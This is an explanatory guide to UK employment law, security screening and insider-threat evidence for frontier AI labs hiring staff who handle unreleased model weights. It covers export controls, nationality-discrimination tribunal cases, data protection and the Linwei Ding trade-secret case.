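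Defence research has separate checks, which also apply to British citizens. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Defence research security*, researchers without clearance who work on defence-funded projects may have to pass BPSS. On contracts with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), they may instead complete the Research Worker Personal Particulars form, which adds checks suited to academic careers. Officials can reject a researcher without giving specific reasons. An AI company that accepted such a contract would probably face similar checks on the staff assigned to it, but not on its other staff. Researchers at Dstl's core sites must be UK nationals with security clearance.

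### Sharing technical knowledge under export control

Companies and universities need a licence to export items on the government's control lists. The lists include military equipment and "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military applications. They cover software and technical documents as well as physical goods, so emailing a file abroad can count as an export.

The UK's ordinary export controls depend on where technology is sent, not on the recipient's nationality. An employer may need a licence if a researcher in London emails a controlled design to a colleague in Singapore, but normally doesn't need one if a Singaporean colleague reads it in the London office, because the design hasn't left the country. American law is stricter about foreign employees.

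British controls on technology transfers are broader when the technology is for weapons of mass destruction. They cover transfers inside the UK, transfers that a British person makes from abroad, and non-electronic transfers to other countries. If an employer suspected that a colleague wanted its research for a chemical weapons programme, the controls could apply to sharing it even if both were in London.

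An item that is not on any list may also need a licence if it is for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The rule also covers the police and security forces of those countries, which matters for software such as facial recognition.

#### Published and basic research

The dual-use rules exempt technology in the public domain, meaning information that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. A researcher can send a published paper to anyone under these rules. The rules also exempt basic scientific research, which is work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles rather than to achieve a practical goal. An unpublished draft is not in the public domain just because its author intends to publish it, but it may still qualify as basic research.

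Neither exemption would help a frontier lab much, because its most valuable work is secret and has a practical aim. But even without an exemption, a lab needs a licence only if its technology is on a control list or there is a concern about how someone will use it. The government finished a review of emerging technologies in 2025 and judged the export control system "agile and effective". It promised more guidance and closer coordination, but none of its published conclusions is specific to AI.

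#### Asking about a foreign organisation

Exporters can ask the government's End-User Advisory Service whether it has weapons or military concerns about a named organisation or person they want to do business with. The service completed 9,827 enquiries in 2025, and officials sent 1,085 letters of concern, about one for every nine enquiries.

Private companies can rarely get an official opinion on a named party, so a lab planning to send technology to a foreign institute could reasonably use this service. The service is for exports, however, so it is no substitute for vetting a job applicant, and a reply that raises no concern about an institute is little evidence about the individuals who have worked there.

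### The National Security Act 2023

The National Security Act covers espionage, foreign interference and related crimes. For a private lab, the most relevant offence is obtaining or disclosing a trade secret without authority, on behalf of or for the benefit of a foreign power. The maximum sentence is 14 years. Under the Act, a trade secret must have industrial, economic or military value that would be reduced if the secret became widely known, and its owner could reasonably be expected to protect it. An unreleased model's weights appear to meet that definition.

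The Act can protect a lab's secrets even though the lab cannot obtain vetting for its staff, because the information does not have to be classified or belong to the government. It applies to both British and foreign employees.

In June 2026 ministers sought wider powers, introducing a bill to let the home secretary designate organisations linked to foreign states. The plans, set out in the Home Office's *New powers to crack down on hostile foreign state organisations* (2026), would make it a crime to assist a designated organisation or take its money, again with a maximum of 14 years in prison. This could affect researchers with paid consultancies abroad, but only if the organisation paying them was designated.

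### The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme

Part 4 of the same Act created FIRS, which the Home Office's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025) describes as a way to better understand what foreign states direct people to do in Britain. The scheme opened on 1 July 2025 and has two tiers.

The political tier covers arrangements in which any foreign state directs someone to influence British politics, for example by lobbying ministers. The enhanced tier applies only to states that ministers specify, but it covers almost any activity those states direct in Britain, including research. When the scheme opened, the enhanced tier included Russia and Iran but not China. Ministers can add states by regulation, so employers should check the current list.

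Registration depends on whether a foreign state directs the activity, either by giving an order or by making a request backed by payment or pressure. A grant that leaves the researcher free to choose the work would not normally count as direction. If a Russian ministry paid a visiting scientist to carry out a particular AI project at a British university, the arrangement would need registering under the enhanced tier. Under the list as it stood at launch, the same arrangement with a Chinese ministry would have needed registering only if it involved political influence.

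An employer can learn little about a recruit from the public register, which mainly covers political influence. Even a properly registered research arrangement may not appear there. A search is free and might reveal a lobbying role left off a CV, but finding nothing is almost worthless as evidence, because most foreign ties do not require registration and a spy would not register.

Employers can get more from the scheme by asking on a foreign-ties form whether a foreign state has directed any of the person's work and, if so, whether they have registered it. An honest researcher may not have realised that there was anything to declare.

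### Punishment after the event

Apart from ATAS and the defence checks, these laws work mainly by deterrence. They give an honest employee a strong reason to refuse a suspicious consultancy, and they give the police an offence to charge people with if the employee accepts. FIRS helps because prosecutors can charge someone with failing to register an arrangement without having to prove espionage.

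There are few export control cases. In 2025 HMRC reached four settlements with exporters, worth about £4.3 million in total, and prosecutors decided to bring charges in two criminal cases. Inspectors carried out 383 compliance checks, but they visit organisations that already hold certain licences, so they would not ordinarily visit a lab that had never applied for one.

Prosecution is also least effective in the cases a frontier lab has most reason to fear. The semiconductor researcher in NPSA's example was already abroad when the university found the downloads, and British police can do little about someone who stays in a country that will not extradite them. Even a successful prosecution would not recover copied model weights. Someone whose family is threatened by a foreign government may also fear that government more than prosecution in Britain.

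The table shows how each rule applies to a university, to a private lab without a student sponsor licence, and to a visiting researcher.

| Rule | University | Private AI lab | Visiting researcher | Official check before work starts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | Yes, for listed research by non-exempt nationals on certain visas | No | Yes at a university, if from a non-exempt country and doing listed research; no at the lab | Yes |
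| Defence research checks | On defence-funded projects | Only if it takes on such work | If the visitor joins such work | Yes |
| Export control | Yes, mainly for transfers abroad | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, including for files taken home | No check on the person; some transfers need a licence |
| National Security Act offences | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FIRS | If a foreign state directs activity that falls within either tier | On the same terms | On the same terms | No |

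## Deciding on concerns and incomplete checks within the law

Once the results arrive, the employer has to decide what to do about a false date, an old conviction or a missing police certificate. It can clear the candidate, ask for an explanation, hire with restrictions, or withdraw the offer. The Equality Act 2010 and data protection law limit that choice, and employers are especially likely to break these laws when the concern involves a foreign state.

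### Turning results into a decision

According to NPSA, most results need no interpretation because the information is either true or false. It is harder to tell why information is false. A candidate who gives the wrong leaving date for a job may have misremembered it or may be hiding a dismissal.

The UK government's BPSS lists ten possible reasons for concern: illegal activity, undeclared convictions, dismissals, false or unsupported claims on a CV, unverifiable qualifications, unexplained gaps, doubtful documents, bad or unanswered references, conflicts of interest from a second job, and evasiveness. It does not rank them, though some are clearly more serious than others. A forged degree certificate, which is evidence of dishonesty, matters more than an unanswered reference request, which may mean only that the former employer has closed. Only the item about second jobs is close to the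 foreign ties that Trusted Research covers, so an employer with sensitive research should add undeclared funding and obligations to its own list.

If the checks are complete and raise no concern, the employer should clear the candidate. A manager who delays clearance because of vague unease has no reason that anyone could test, and may be reacting to the candidate's name or accent.

If a check turns up a problem, the next step is nearly always to ask the candidate about it. The UK government recommends giving candidates an early opportunity to explain a discrepancy and supply evidence. But a dishonest candidate then learns what the employer has found and can prepare a story. The employer can reduce that risk by asking an open question first ("Who paid for your second year in Lyon?") and checking the answer with someone the candidate did not nominate.

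In *Ngole v Touchstone*, the employer withdrew a conditional offer after discovering Facebook posts in which the candidate called homosexuality sinful, and only then invited him to a second interview. According to the law firm Backhouse Jones, an employment tribunal found that the first withdrawal was direct discrimination because of religion or belief, but rejected his complaints about the second interview and the final refusal. The Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT), whose rulings bind employment tribunals, later found legal errors in parts of that analysis. The case therefore settles little, but the employer would have been in a better position if it had talked to him before withdrawing the offer.

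Hiring someone with restrictions makes sense when limiting their access would reduce the particular risk. For example, a researcher with a consultancy at a rival firm can work on an unrelated project until the consultancy ends. Restrictions are a poor answer to proven deception, because the employer would be relying on the candidate to respect the limits after catching that candidate lying.

An employer has to withdraw a job offer if the candidate has no right to work. Otherwise, the strongest reason to withdraw it is that the candidate lied about something that matters to the post. The reason not to withdraw it quickly is that the evidence may be wrong, for example because a former employer recorded the wrong dates.

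NPSA says the business manager often makes the final judgement, and advises involving security and personnel staff, and a lawyer if necessary, in complex cases. The manager knows the job best, but also has a vacancy to fill and may already have chosen the candidate. Requiring a second signature from someone outside the team would be safer for the most sensitive posts. NPSA wants employers to record their reasons whether they hire or refuse, and under BPSS they must also tell a rejected candidate the outcome.

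### Weighing a conviction

A conviction should not automatically rule someone out. For unspent convictions, the only kind most employers may consider, BPSS requires the employer to weigh seven factors:

- whether the offence casts doubt on the reputation of the person or the organisation;
- whether it would affect the person's ability to do the job;
- whether it is relevant to the particular post;
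- how long ago it happened;
- its background and nature;
- its seriousness;
- whether there is a pattern of offences.

NPSA adds the applicant's age at the time, their conduct since, and their explanation.

Relevance to the post is the most useful of these factors, and reputation is the least useful because almost any conviction could embarrass an employer. For an engineer who will handle model weights, a recent conviction for computer misuse or for selling a former employer's data is relevant, but a drink-driving conviction is not unless the job involves driving or the candidate concealed it when asked. Employers can treat candidates more consistently if they decide in advance which offences would normally be unacceptable for a post.

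### When a check cannot be finished

Suppose the engineer from India has supplied good references from Zurich and Singapore, but her Singapore police certificate has not arrived after two months. Her file contains nothing false, but the employer knows less than it wanted to.

The UK government allows an employer in this position either to hire the person and manage the risk, or not to employ them. It gives limited UK residency as an example of when an employer might hire. NPSA describes how to hire in stages. The employer first checks identity and right to work, then allows temporary, managed access while continuing the checks in the country where the applicant most recently lived. Full employment depends on the results.

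Sometimes an employer cannot get enough assurance by any route and has to reject the applicant. NPSA says this should not reflect on the applicant's honesty or integrity. The reason on file should therefore be "insufficient evidence for this post", not "failed screening", which a later recruiter could easily misread.

The argument for hiring someone whose police certificate is missing is that the gap usually reflects how a foreign records office works, and that rejecting everyone with an incomplete file would exclude many honest immigrants. The argument against is that a spy would benefit from the same leniency. Foreign governments also control their own police records, so a hostile state could supply a clean certificate for its agent while an honest exile from the same country waited indefinitely. A lab should therefore not base its decision on whether a certificate arrives, and should look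 for independent evidence, such as references from former colleagues it has found itself.

A restricted start works only if the restrictions are specific. Before the engineer's first day, the lab should write down which files she cannot open, who will supervise her, which checks are outstanding, and the date on which someone will review the case. She might begin with models the lab has already published. If she cannot do the job without immediate access to unreleased weights, the lab should postpone her start, because her manager would otherwise have to waive the restrictions in the first week.

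### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under the Equality Act, race includes colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. The Act therefore protects a British citizen whose parents came from India against an employer's assumptions about India as well as about British people.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic such as race. A good business reason is no defence to direct race discrimination, so the employer needs a specific exception in the Act. Indirect discrimination concerns rules that apply to everyone. An employment tribunal explained in *Miss A Epelle v Clyde Co LLP Others* that such a rule is unlawful if it puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

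A lab that refused all Iranian nationals would be discriminating directly. A lab that required ten years of British addresses from every recruit would put foreign nationals at a disadvantage, and would have to justify the rule. Justifying it would be difficult if a supervised start could deal with the same risk, so NPSA's staged approach is also a legal precaution.

An employer with sound reasons for rejecting a candidate can still lose a discrimination claim if nationality was also a reason, even if it was not the main one. In *HMRC v Saldanha*, as reported by Employment Cases Update, the tax authority withdrew a posting partly because it thought the employee might suffer stress from discrimination there. The EAT upheld the finding of race discrimination because race only needed to be one of the reasons.

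Extra checks can also lead to discrimination claims. In Employment Cases Update's *Olatinwo v QualityCourse Ltd T/A Transline Group*, an applicant argued that the company had made a further check on his immigration documents because of a stereotype about Nigerians. The company said the reason was a residence card in an expired passport. The tribunal accepted this, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal allowed his appeal because the tribunal had not properly applied the rules, including the burden of proof. Once the facts suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that race played no part.

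#### Thirty-seven relatives in India

The clearest warning about foreign ties is the Employment Tribunals case *Mr V Patel v Home Office* (2018). Patel, a British-born official who already held SC clearance, accepted a posting to New Delhi as an immigration liaison officer. On a security form covering close and extended relatives abroad, he listed 37 people with his mother's help, none closer than an uncle or aunt. In January 2017 the Home Office sent his official posting letter at 11:48 and withdrew the posting at 13:52.

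The security manager relied on the number of relatives and did not ask how well Patel knew them. He also told the tribunal that dual nationality, naturalisation or a different "country of origin" could create a conflict of interest. The tribunal concluded that the manager doubted Patel's loyalty because of Patel's Indian origin, which was direct discrimination. Patel's indirect discrimination claim also succeeded. It concerned the practice of treating extensive family in the host country as a risk, and the Home Office accepted that people of Indian ethnicity were more likely to have extensive family there.

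One Home Office witness argued that having 37 relatives made an improper approach 37 times as likely. The tribunal called this reasoning unsophisticated, but the arithmetic is roughly right if each relative has the same small, independent chance of making an approach. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, the combined chance would be about 1 in 2,700. The tribunal's stronger point was that the total remained very small, since the witness knew of only one approach through a relative in any country. The number of relatives was also no evidence of whether Patel would agree to such a request.

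The manager accepted that an interview might have shown that the relationships were too remote to matter. An employer that wants to know about pressure through relatives should ask about close contact and actual approaches, and hear the answer before deciding.

### The national security exception

Under the exception in *Equality Act 2010, Section 192* (2010), a person does not break the Act by doing "anything it is proportionate to do" for the purpose of safeguarding national security. The official notes on *Section 192* give the example of denying people of a particular nationality access to sensitive information, which is lawful if it is a proportionate way to guard against terrorist attacks.

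The words "a person" cover private companies as well as government departments. It is difficult to prove that the action was proportionate, as a defence contractor found when it removed an engineer with two passports.

#### Narli v Babcock

The Employment Tribunal case *Mr N Narli v Babcock Integrated Technology Ltd* (2024) concerned a mechanical engineer with British and Turkish nationality. He had passed BPSS and started work on equipment for Britain's future nuclear submarines on 8 August 2022. Three days later Babcock ended his engagement because of his dual nationality. Its contract barred anyone who was "not a UK National" from certain information and sites, and the manager believed that a UK national was someone with only British nationality.

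Babcock relied on three exceptions, and all of them failed.

| Exception | What the tribunal decided |
|---|---|
| National security (section 192) | Babcock did act for that purpose, but removing Narli was not proportionate |
| Occupational requirement (Schedule 9) | The work did not require British nationality alone |
| Condition imposed by a minister (Schedule 23) | The contract terms did in effect come from a minister, but they did not exclude dual nationals |

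The manager's sincere belief was enough to show his purpose, but proportionality is an objective test. He had learned the supposed rule from colleagues and checked it with Babcock's security team, but the company produced no document supporting it. Babcock could have asked its customer what the term meant or applied for permission to keep Narli, which would probably have taken two or three weeks. The tribunal did not think that was too long.

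Babcock also argued that the rule had to exclude dual nationals because otherwise someone with a Russian or Chinese passport could see the material. The tribunal replied that such a person could give up the second passport just before starting and still satisfy Babcock's rule. It had seen no evidence that dual nationals were a greater risk than people who now held only British nationality.

In the later judgment on compensation, *Mr Neva Narli v Babcock Integrated Technology Ltd*, the employment tribunal awarded £11,419.56 for lost earnings and other financial losses and £10,000 for injury to feelings, which came to £23,511.30 with interest. That is a small sum for a large company, but discrimination awards have no upper limit, and a highly paid AI researcher could lose far more in earnings.

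Babcock normally required SC clearance for unescorted access to the production building because it had other contracts under American arms export rules. The tribunal accepted that requirement and estimated a 40% chance that Narli would have lost the work two weeks later anyway for lack of clearance. A rule about clearance was therefore easier to defend than one about passports. The Schedule 23 exception covers conditions set by British ministers, so a nationality condition set by an American customer would not qualify on that ground.

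#### Xu v Binary AI

An AI company won the case that looks most helpful to a frontier lab. *AI company did not racially discriminate against Chinese candidate, rules tribunal* (McCulloch, 2025) describes a start-up that looked for hidden backdoors in software under a contract with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence laboratory. Its founder told a Chinese applicant, Tianlin Xu, that he was rejecting her "on the sole basis of your nationality". She sued for direct and indirect race discrimination, and the decision, *Ms T Xu v Binary.ai Ltd* (Employment Tribunals, 2025), records that both claims failed.

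The facts of Xu's case support a narrower conclusion than McCulloch's opening claim that refusing to employ Chinese nationals in sensitive national security jobs is not discrimination. The judge found that the company stopped considering Xu because a better candidate had accepted the job. NTD's *Rejecting Chinese From Security Jobs Not Racist, UK Tribunal Rules* (2025) adds that the successful candidate had held clearance before and wanted a lower salary, and that the founder had blamed nationality to let Xu down gently. The judge also reasoned that the obstacle was her inability to get security clearance, "not nationality per se", and that this would apply to anyone who could not get it.

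This distinction is open to question, because the official the founder consulted had written that they could no longer fund Chinese nationals for such work, however long they had lived in Britain. If clearance depends on nationality, a clearance requirement can have much the same effect as a nationality rule. The decision does not bind other employment tribunals.

A frontier lab without a government contract could not use the same argument, because its jobs don't require clearance. If its founder sent an email like the one Xu received, the lab would have to prove that nationality played no part in the decision or persuade a tribunal that section 192 applied.

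#### Whether a private lab can rely on section 192

A lab can invoke the exception in principle but should not base its hiring policy on it. The private employers in these cases were working on defence contracts. A lab that refused a researcher to protect its own unreleased model would first have to show that it was safeguarding national security and not just its commercial position. That argument is plausible for the most capable models because of what stolen weights might allow a hostile state to do. The lab would then have to explain why separate projects, restricted accounts or supervision would not have been enough. It could support its case with written advice from a government body about a specific threat, but not with a general belief that citizens of one country are risky.

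One advantage government employers have over a lab is a separate exception for nationality rules in Crown employment, which private companies cannot use. The Ministry of Defence relied on it in the Employment Tribunal case *Mr F G Chirila v The Ministry of Defence* after rejecting an applicant who was not British.

Departments can also defend some decisions with evidence that the claimant never sees. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), reported by Employment Cases Update, an immigration officer said the Home Office had stereotyped him as a Muslim of Pakistani origin. The department said it was concerned about his association with people suspected of terrorism, and the Supreme Court considered whether tribunals could hear such evidence in closed session. In *Home Office v Shah* (2025), also reported by Employment Cases Update, the EAT overturned an order to give another immigration officer a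 summary of the secret defence. He had brought his claim in December 2018, according to The National Archives, so the parties were still arguing about procedure more than six years later.

Some security refusals need no exception. In *Storey v GCHQ*, as reported by Employment Cases Update, the tribunal found that the agency had acted on security concerns about the claimant, not on his disability or religious beliefs. A private employer can succeed in the same way if it has a specific concern that it would apply to anyone, but it will normally have to explain that concern in open court. Babcock did so even though its case was about nuclear submarines, because both sides agreed that no national security issue required a closed hearing.

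### Data protection

Under the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, employers also need a lawful basis for every use of personal information, including holding what they find in screening. For a right-to-work check, the basis is the employer's legal obligation. For most other screening by a private company, it is likely to be "legitimate interests", which means the employer has a genuine need for the information and the candidate's interests do not outweigh that need.

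NPSA's sample forms have the applicant sign to show explicit consent, but consent counts only if the person can freely refuse, and under BPSS a candidate who refuses loses the offer. An employer should therefore explain the checks in a privacy notice and use its own need for them, rather than consent, as the legal basis, even if it also collects a signature.

The employer must limit itself to what is necessary for the purpose, which is another reason to start from the role. A lab can explain why it asks about foreign funding when someone will have access to unreleased weights, but it could hardly give the same explanation for a receptionist. BPSS requires the employer to confirm that any additional check is proportionate and lawful, and to tell candidates about it.

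Some information has stronger legal protection. To use criminal-record data, an employer must have a lawful basis and meet a further condition under the Data Protection Act 2018. An employer must also meet a further condition to use information about ethnic origin, political opinions or religion, and a search of someone's social media can easily reveal all three.

A secret search is hard to reconcile with the duty to be open with candidates. Employers should not create a false profile or ask a mutual friend for access to private posts. NPSA advises employers to define in their policy what online material would count against an applicant, and to keep results only while there is a genuine business need. It helps to have someone outside the hiring team do the search and pass on only what is relevant to the post. The hiring manager then does not learn details such as the candidate's religion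 from the search, which makes it harder to claim later that they influenced the decision.

#### Automated decisions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on significant decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Previously, employers could make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as with explicit consent. They can now do so more freely, as long as they tell candidates about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as ethnic origin or political opinions.

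Greater legal freedom does not make automated rejection a good idea. Software can flag two identical CVs or a certificate with the wrong date of birth, but it cannot tell whether a candidate concealed a grant or forgot to mention it. If a manager approves every automated score without opening the file, the employer cannot honestly claim that a person made the decision.

#### The candidate's right to see the file

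Candidates can ask for a copy of the personal information an employer holds about them, including interview notes and emails about their case. The employer normally has one month to answer. It may withhold references given in confidence and may need to protect other people's information, but it can't refuse because the contents are embarrassing. Everyone involved should therefore write notes they would be willing to show the candidate. For example, "Did not declare a grant from 2024; asked on 3 March; explanation attached" is a useful record, while "Not sure about her loyalties" does nothing for security and could be damaging at a tribunal.

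### One foreign state, two candidates

Suppose two researchers apply to a London lab for posts with access to unreleased model weights. Clare is a British citizen. For two years a foreign state's talent programme has paid her £20,000 a year, and in return she sends its institute a report on her research every six months. Daniel holds that state's passport. He moved to Britain at nine, a British research council paid for his doctorate, and he has no contact with the state's institutions.

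The lab gives both of them the same form as everyone else who joins the project. The form asks about funding, other posts and obligations in the past five years. Both answer "none". A search of their publications finds a paper in which Clare thanks the talent programme for its support, but nothing that contradicts Daniel's answers.

The lab clears Daniel. It has no more reason to question him further than to question a British colleague with the same record, and questioning him only because of his nationality would be direct discrimination.

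The lab asks Clare to explain. If she misunderstood the question, shows the lab the agreement and ends it, the lab could hire her and keep her away from the weights until the institute confirms in writing that she has no remaining obligations to it. If she wants to keep the payments and the reporting duty, the lab should withdraw the offer, because she would be working for two organisations with conflicting claims on her research. It should do the same if she denies the funding after seeing the evidence. Neither her nationality nor anyone else's is part of the reason in any of these cases.

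If the lab had asked only holders of that state's passport, it would have questioned Daniel and hired Clare.

| Question | Lawful use |
|---|---|
| "Has any government or state-funded body outside the UK paid you in the past five years?" | Yes, if everyone joining the sensitive project has to answer |
| "Must you report, share or return anything to another organisation?" | Yes, on the same terms |
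| "Has anyone put pressure on you or your family to obtain information?" | Yes, on the same terms, with an offer of help |
| "Which passports do you hold?" | For right to work, or where a legal rule or government contract depends on the answer; not as a measure of trust |
| "How many relatives do you have in your country of origin?" | Avoid; it closely resembles the approach in the Patel case |
| "Would you put Britain first in a conflict with your home country?" | Avoid; it assumes divided loyalty from origin, and a spy would say yes |

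Asking everyone still carries some legal risk, because citizens of some countries will tend to have more to declare and the form could disadvantage them as a group. They could then claim indirect discrimination, which the lab can answer by showing why the project needs the questions and how it limits their use. The lab would have no such defence to a claim of direct discrimination unless section 192 applied.

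Some security specialists would object that a state often has more power over its own citizens than over foreigners, particularly citizens whose parents still live there. That is true, but regularly asking all staff on the project whether they are under pressure addresses this better than a ban, because Clare's sponsors could also threaten to expose her.

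## What screening catches and what it misses

Clare's ties to a foreign talent programme were easy to find because they existed before she applied and she had acknowledged them in print. Many real insiders have nothing to hide when they join. A check before employment can find only what already exists, so its value depends on how many insiders have made plans or lied by the time it is done.

### Three routes to an insider act

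Some people take a job to steal. Some join honestly and act later because an outsider recruits or coerces them. Others join honestly but later decide to act on their own, perhaps because they want money or resent their employer. CPNI (2021) made the same distinctions in its pandemic advice and added former staff who act after leaving.

Screening works best against people who take a job to steal, and mainly when they have to lie to get it. North Korean IT workers must invent an identity, which gives the employer several chances to catch them. A foreign state's agent who applies under their own name, with a real degree and a clean record, will pass all four BPSS checks. In a foreign-ties review, the employer would at least ask who funds them, though an agent can lie in reply.

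Screening at hiring cannot detect a tie to a foreign state that recruits the employee in their third year at the company. It might reveal something the recruiter later uses, such as heavy debts. But INSA warned in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had infiltrated government and commercial databases to collect people's financial, medical and legal records. A recruiter may therefore know more about an engineer's debts than an employer that ran a credit check years earlier.

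The checks are most useful against ordinary fraud. NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, a set of training modules, describes a person who registered as a doctor in Britain in 1995 by claiming a medical degree from Auckland. They had no medical qualification but practised for more than two decades, until they were convicted in 2018 of fraud and theft involving a patient with dementia. A call to the university would probably have exposed the lie at the start. A three-year employment check later in their career might have found nothing wrong, because previous employers could have given genuine references.

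### What the Insider Data Collection Study found

The main British evidence on insiders is the Insider Data Collection Study, which CPNI published in 2013. According to CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk*, the study examined how and why insider acts in the UK and overseas happened and what could have prevented them. NPSA was still using the study in training material updated in November 2025.

NPSA's *Personnel Security Maturity Model Guidance Booklet* reports that in 75% of the insider acts, the person had no malicious intent on joining and their loyalties changed later. At most a quarter of the acts therefore came from people who joined intending to do harm. The true share may be lower, because that quarter could include people whose original intentions nobody could establish.

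According to NPSA's training modules, most cases were self-initiated, meaning the insider saw an opportunity after joining. If these cases made up more than half of the total, later recruitment and coercion accounted for less than a quarter. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, an academic article, also lists coercion as the least frequent form of insider threat.

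Many of the insiders had worked for their organisation for some years before they acted, so long service is weak evidence of loyalty. Financial gain was the most common primary motive, according to CPNI's pandemic advice. Disaffection also contributed to many cases. It was the main reason for some insiders, while others felt no commitment to their employer.

Most of the failings that NPSA identifies from the study happened after recruitment. Some organisations did not regularly use their own technical or financial audits. In others, one department knew about worrying behaviour and did not tell the rest, which delayed any response and let some insiders carry on for longer.

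### What collections of cases leave out

Screening may be able to address more than a quarter of the problem. The study counted insider acts, so its figures leave out anyone the checks turned away before they could commit one.

The same flaw affects an American defence official's remark, quoted by NPSA, that every spy the authorities have caught had passed background checks. This is almost certain to be true, because people who fail the checks do not normally get the job. The official makes a sounder point in saying that "a background check will not predict future behaviour."

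The figures also omit insiders who were never detected. An employee who wrecks a database in anger leaves obvious damage, while a trained agent who quietly copies files may never attract attention. Known cases could therefore understate the share of insiders who joined in order to steal.

Many detected cases also stay private. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) presents figures from a large American collection, but only for publicly documented incidents, most of them from federal criminal courts. It excludes cases that were dismissed or settled out of court, so it would omit one in which a company recovered its files and settled privately with the employee.

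Dark Reading's *Data Security* reports that more than 30% of insiders who sabotaged IT systems had an arrest history, but a 2011 study found that about 30% of American adults had one by the age of 23. An arrest therefore did little to distinguish saboteurs from anyone else, so the first figure is weak support for criminal record checks. In Britain, a basic criminal record certificate does not show arrests.

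Research has also failed to produce a profile that recruiters could use. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 cases from the US Department of Defense between 1985 and 2017 and found behavioural warning signs but no demographic profile. Surveys of ordinary employees are unlikely to produce a usable profile either. So few people betray their employer's trust that a survey of willing respondents will probably reveal little about those who do, according to *No Dark Corners*, which consulted experts on insider threats instead.

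### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into supercomputers for training large models.

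While still at Google, Ding became involved with a Chinese technology company that offered him the post of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, and he also applied to a Chinese government talent programme. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*, he downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before resigning.

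A San Francisco jury convicted the former Google engineer on 29 January 2026 after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury found him guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California described the theft as benefiting China in its announcement that day, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

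That description is now out of date. The judge set aside the espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government during the relevant period. The seven theft convictions stand, and each carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

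None of the four BPSS checks would obviously have flagged Ding in 2019, because nothing in these accounts suggests a false identity, a lack of permission to work, an invented career or an earlier conviction. A foreign-ties review at recruitment would have taken place about three years before the first reported upload, and the outside roles revealed in court date from his time at Google. A ban on Chinese nationals would have excluded him, but it would also have excluded every honest Chinese engineer.

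A yearly declaration of outside work would have had a better chance of catching Ding. He would have had to disclose the job offer and his company or lie about them, and a proven lie would have given Google a reason to investigate. But he could have lied without being caught, and the uploads might have begun before the declaration was due. The most direct evidence was that he moved hundreds of confidential files into a personal account over a year. An employer can look for such transfers without knowing anything about the person's background.

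### Leaks at OpenAI and Anthropic

Personnel checks do even less to prevent theft by outsiders. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at frontier labs, cites this case alongside several more recent ones at Anthropic.

In March 2026 a misconfigured system at Anthropic exposed information about an unreleased model, Mythos Preview. Later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. References and criminal record checks do not prevent errors like these, because honest people make them. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders* states that most insider breaches are not malicious.

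The reported breach in April 2026 is closer to a personnel problem. A group of users whom Anthropic had not approved reached Mythos Preview through a third-party contractor's access on the day the company began a limited release. This is less serious than copying the model's weights, but it still let them use an advanced system without permission.

If a worker at the contractor knowingly shared a login with the group, screening might have turned up a warning, such as a dismissal for a similar breach. If the group guessed or stole the login, screening the contractor's staff would have made no difference. In either case, the people who used the model would not have been screened, because they were not job candidates. The more dependable precautions are to tie each login to one named person and device, and to withdraw a contractor's access when it is no longer needed.

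### Why most warnings are false

A foreign-ties review covers the kind of link that the BPSS checks miss, but it will also flag many innocent people. Suppose a company hires 1,000 people, two of whom act for a foreign state, and the review flags half of those who act for a state and 5% of everyone else. These figures are illustrative assumptions.

The review will flag one of the two agents. It will also flag 5% of the other 998 people, which is about 50. The share of flags that are right is therefore:

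(2 × 0.5) ÷ (2 × 0.5 + 998 × 0.05) = 1 ÷ 50.9, or about 2%.

If the company rejected everyone with a flag, it would turn away about 50 honest people to stop one of the two agents, and would still hire the other. A clean result is only modestly reassuring, because it lowers the chance that a hire is an agent from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 950.

The result changes if the company reviews only the 50 people in its most sensitive posts, but the size of the change depends on whether the agents are among them.

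| Who goes through the review | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 hires | 1 | 49.9 | 2% |
| 50 in sensitive posts, with agents spread evenly across the company | 0.05 | 2.5 | 2% |
| 50 in sensitive posts, including one of the two agents | 0.5 | 2.5 | 17% |
| 50 in sensitive posts, including both agents | 1 | 2.4 | 29% |

*The figures are averages, so 0.05 true flags means one in every 20 companies of this kind.*

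Reviewing fewer people always reduces the number of false flags. Here it falls from about 50 to two or three, few enough for a small security team to investigate properly. But each flag becomes more reliable only if agents are more common in sensitive posts than elsewhere, which is reasonable to expect because someone who wants model weights will try to get a job near them. The company must still keep everyone outside the 50 people reviewed away from the sensitive files, because one of them could be an agent.

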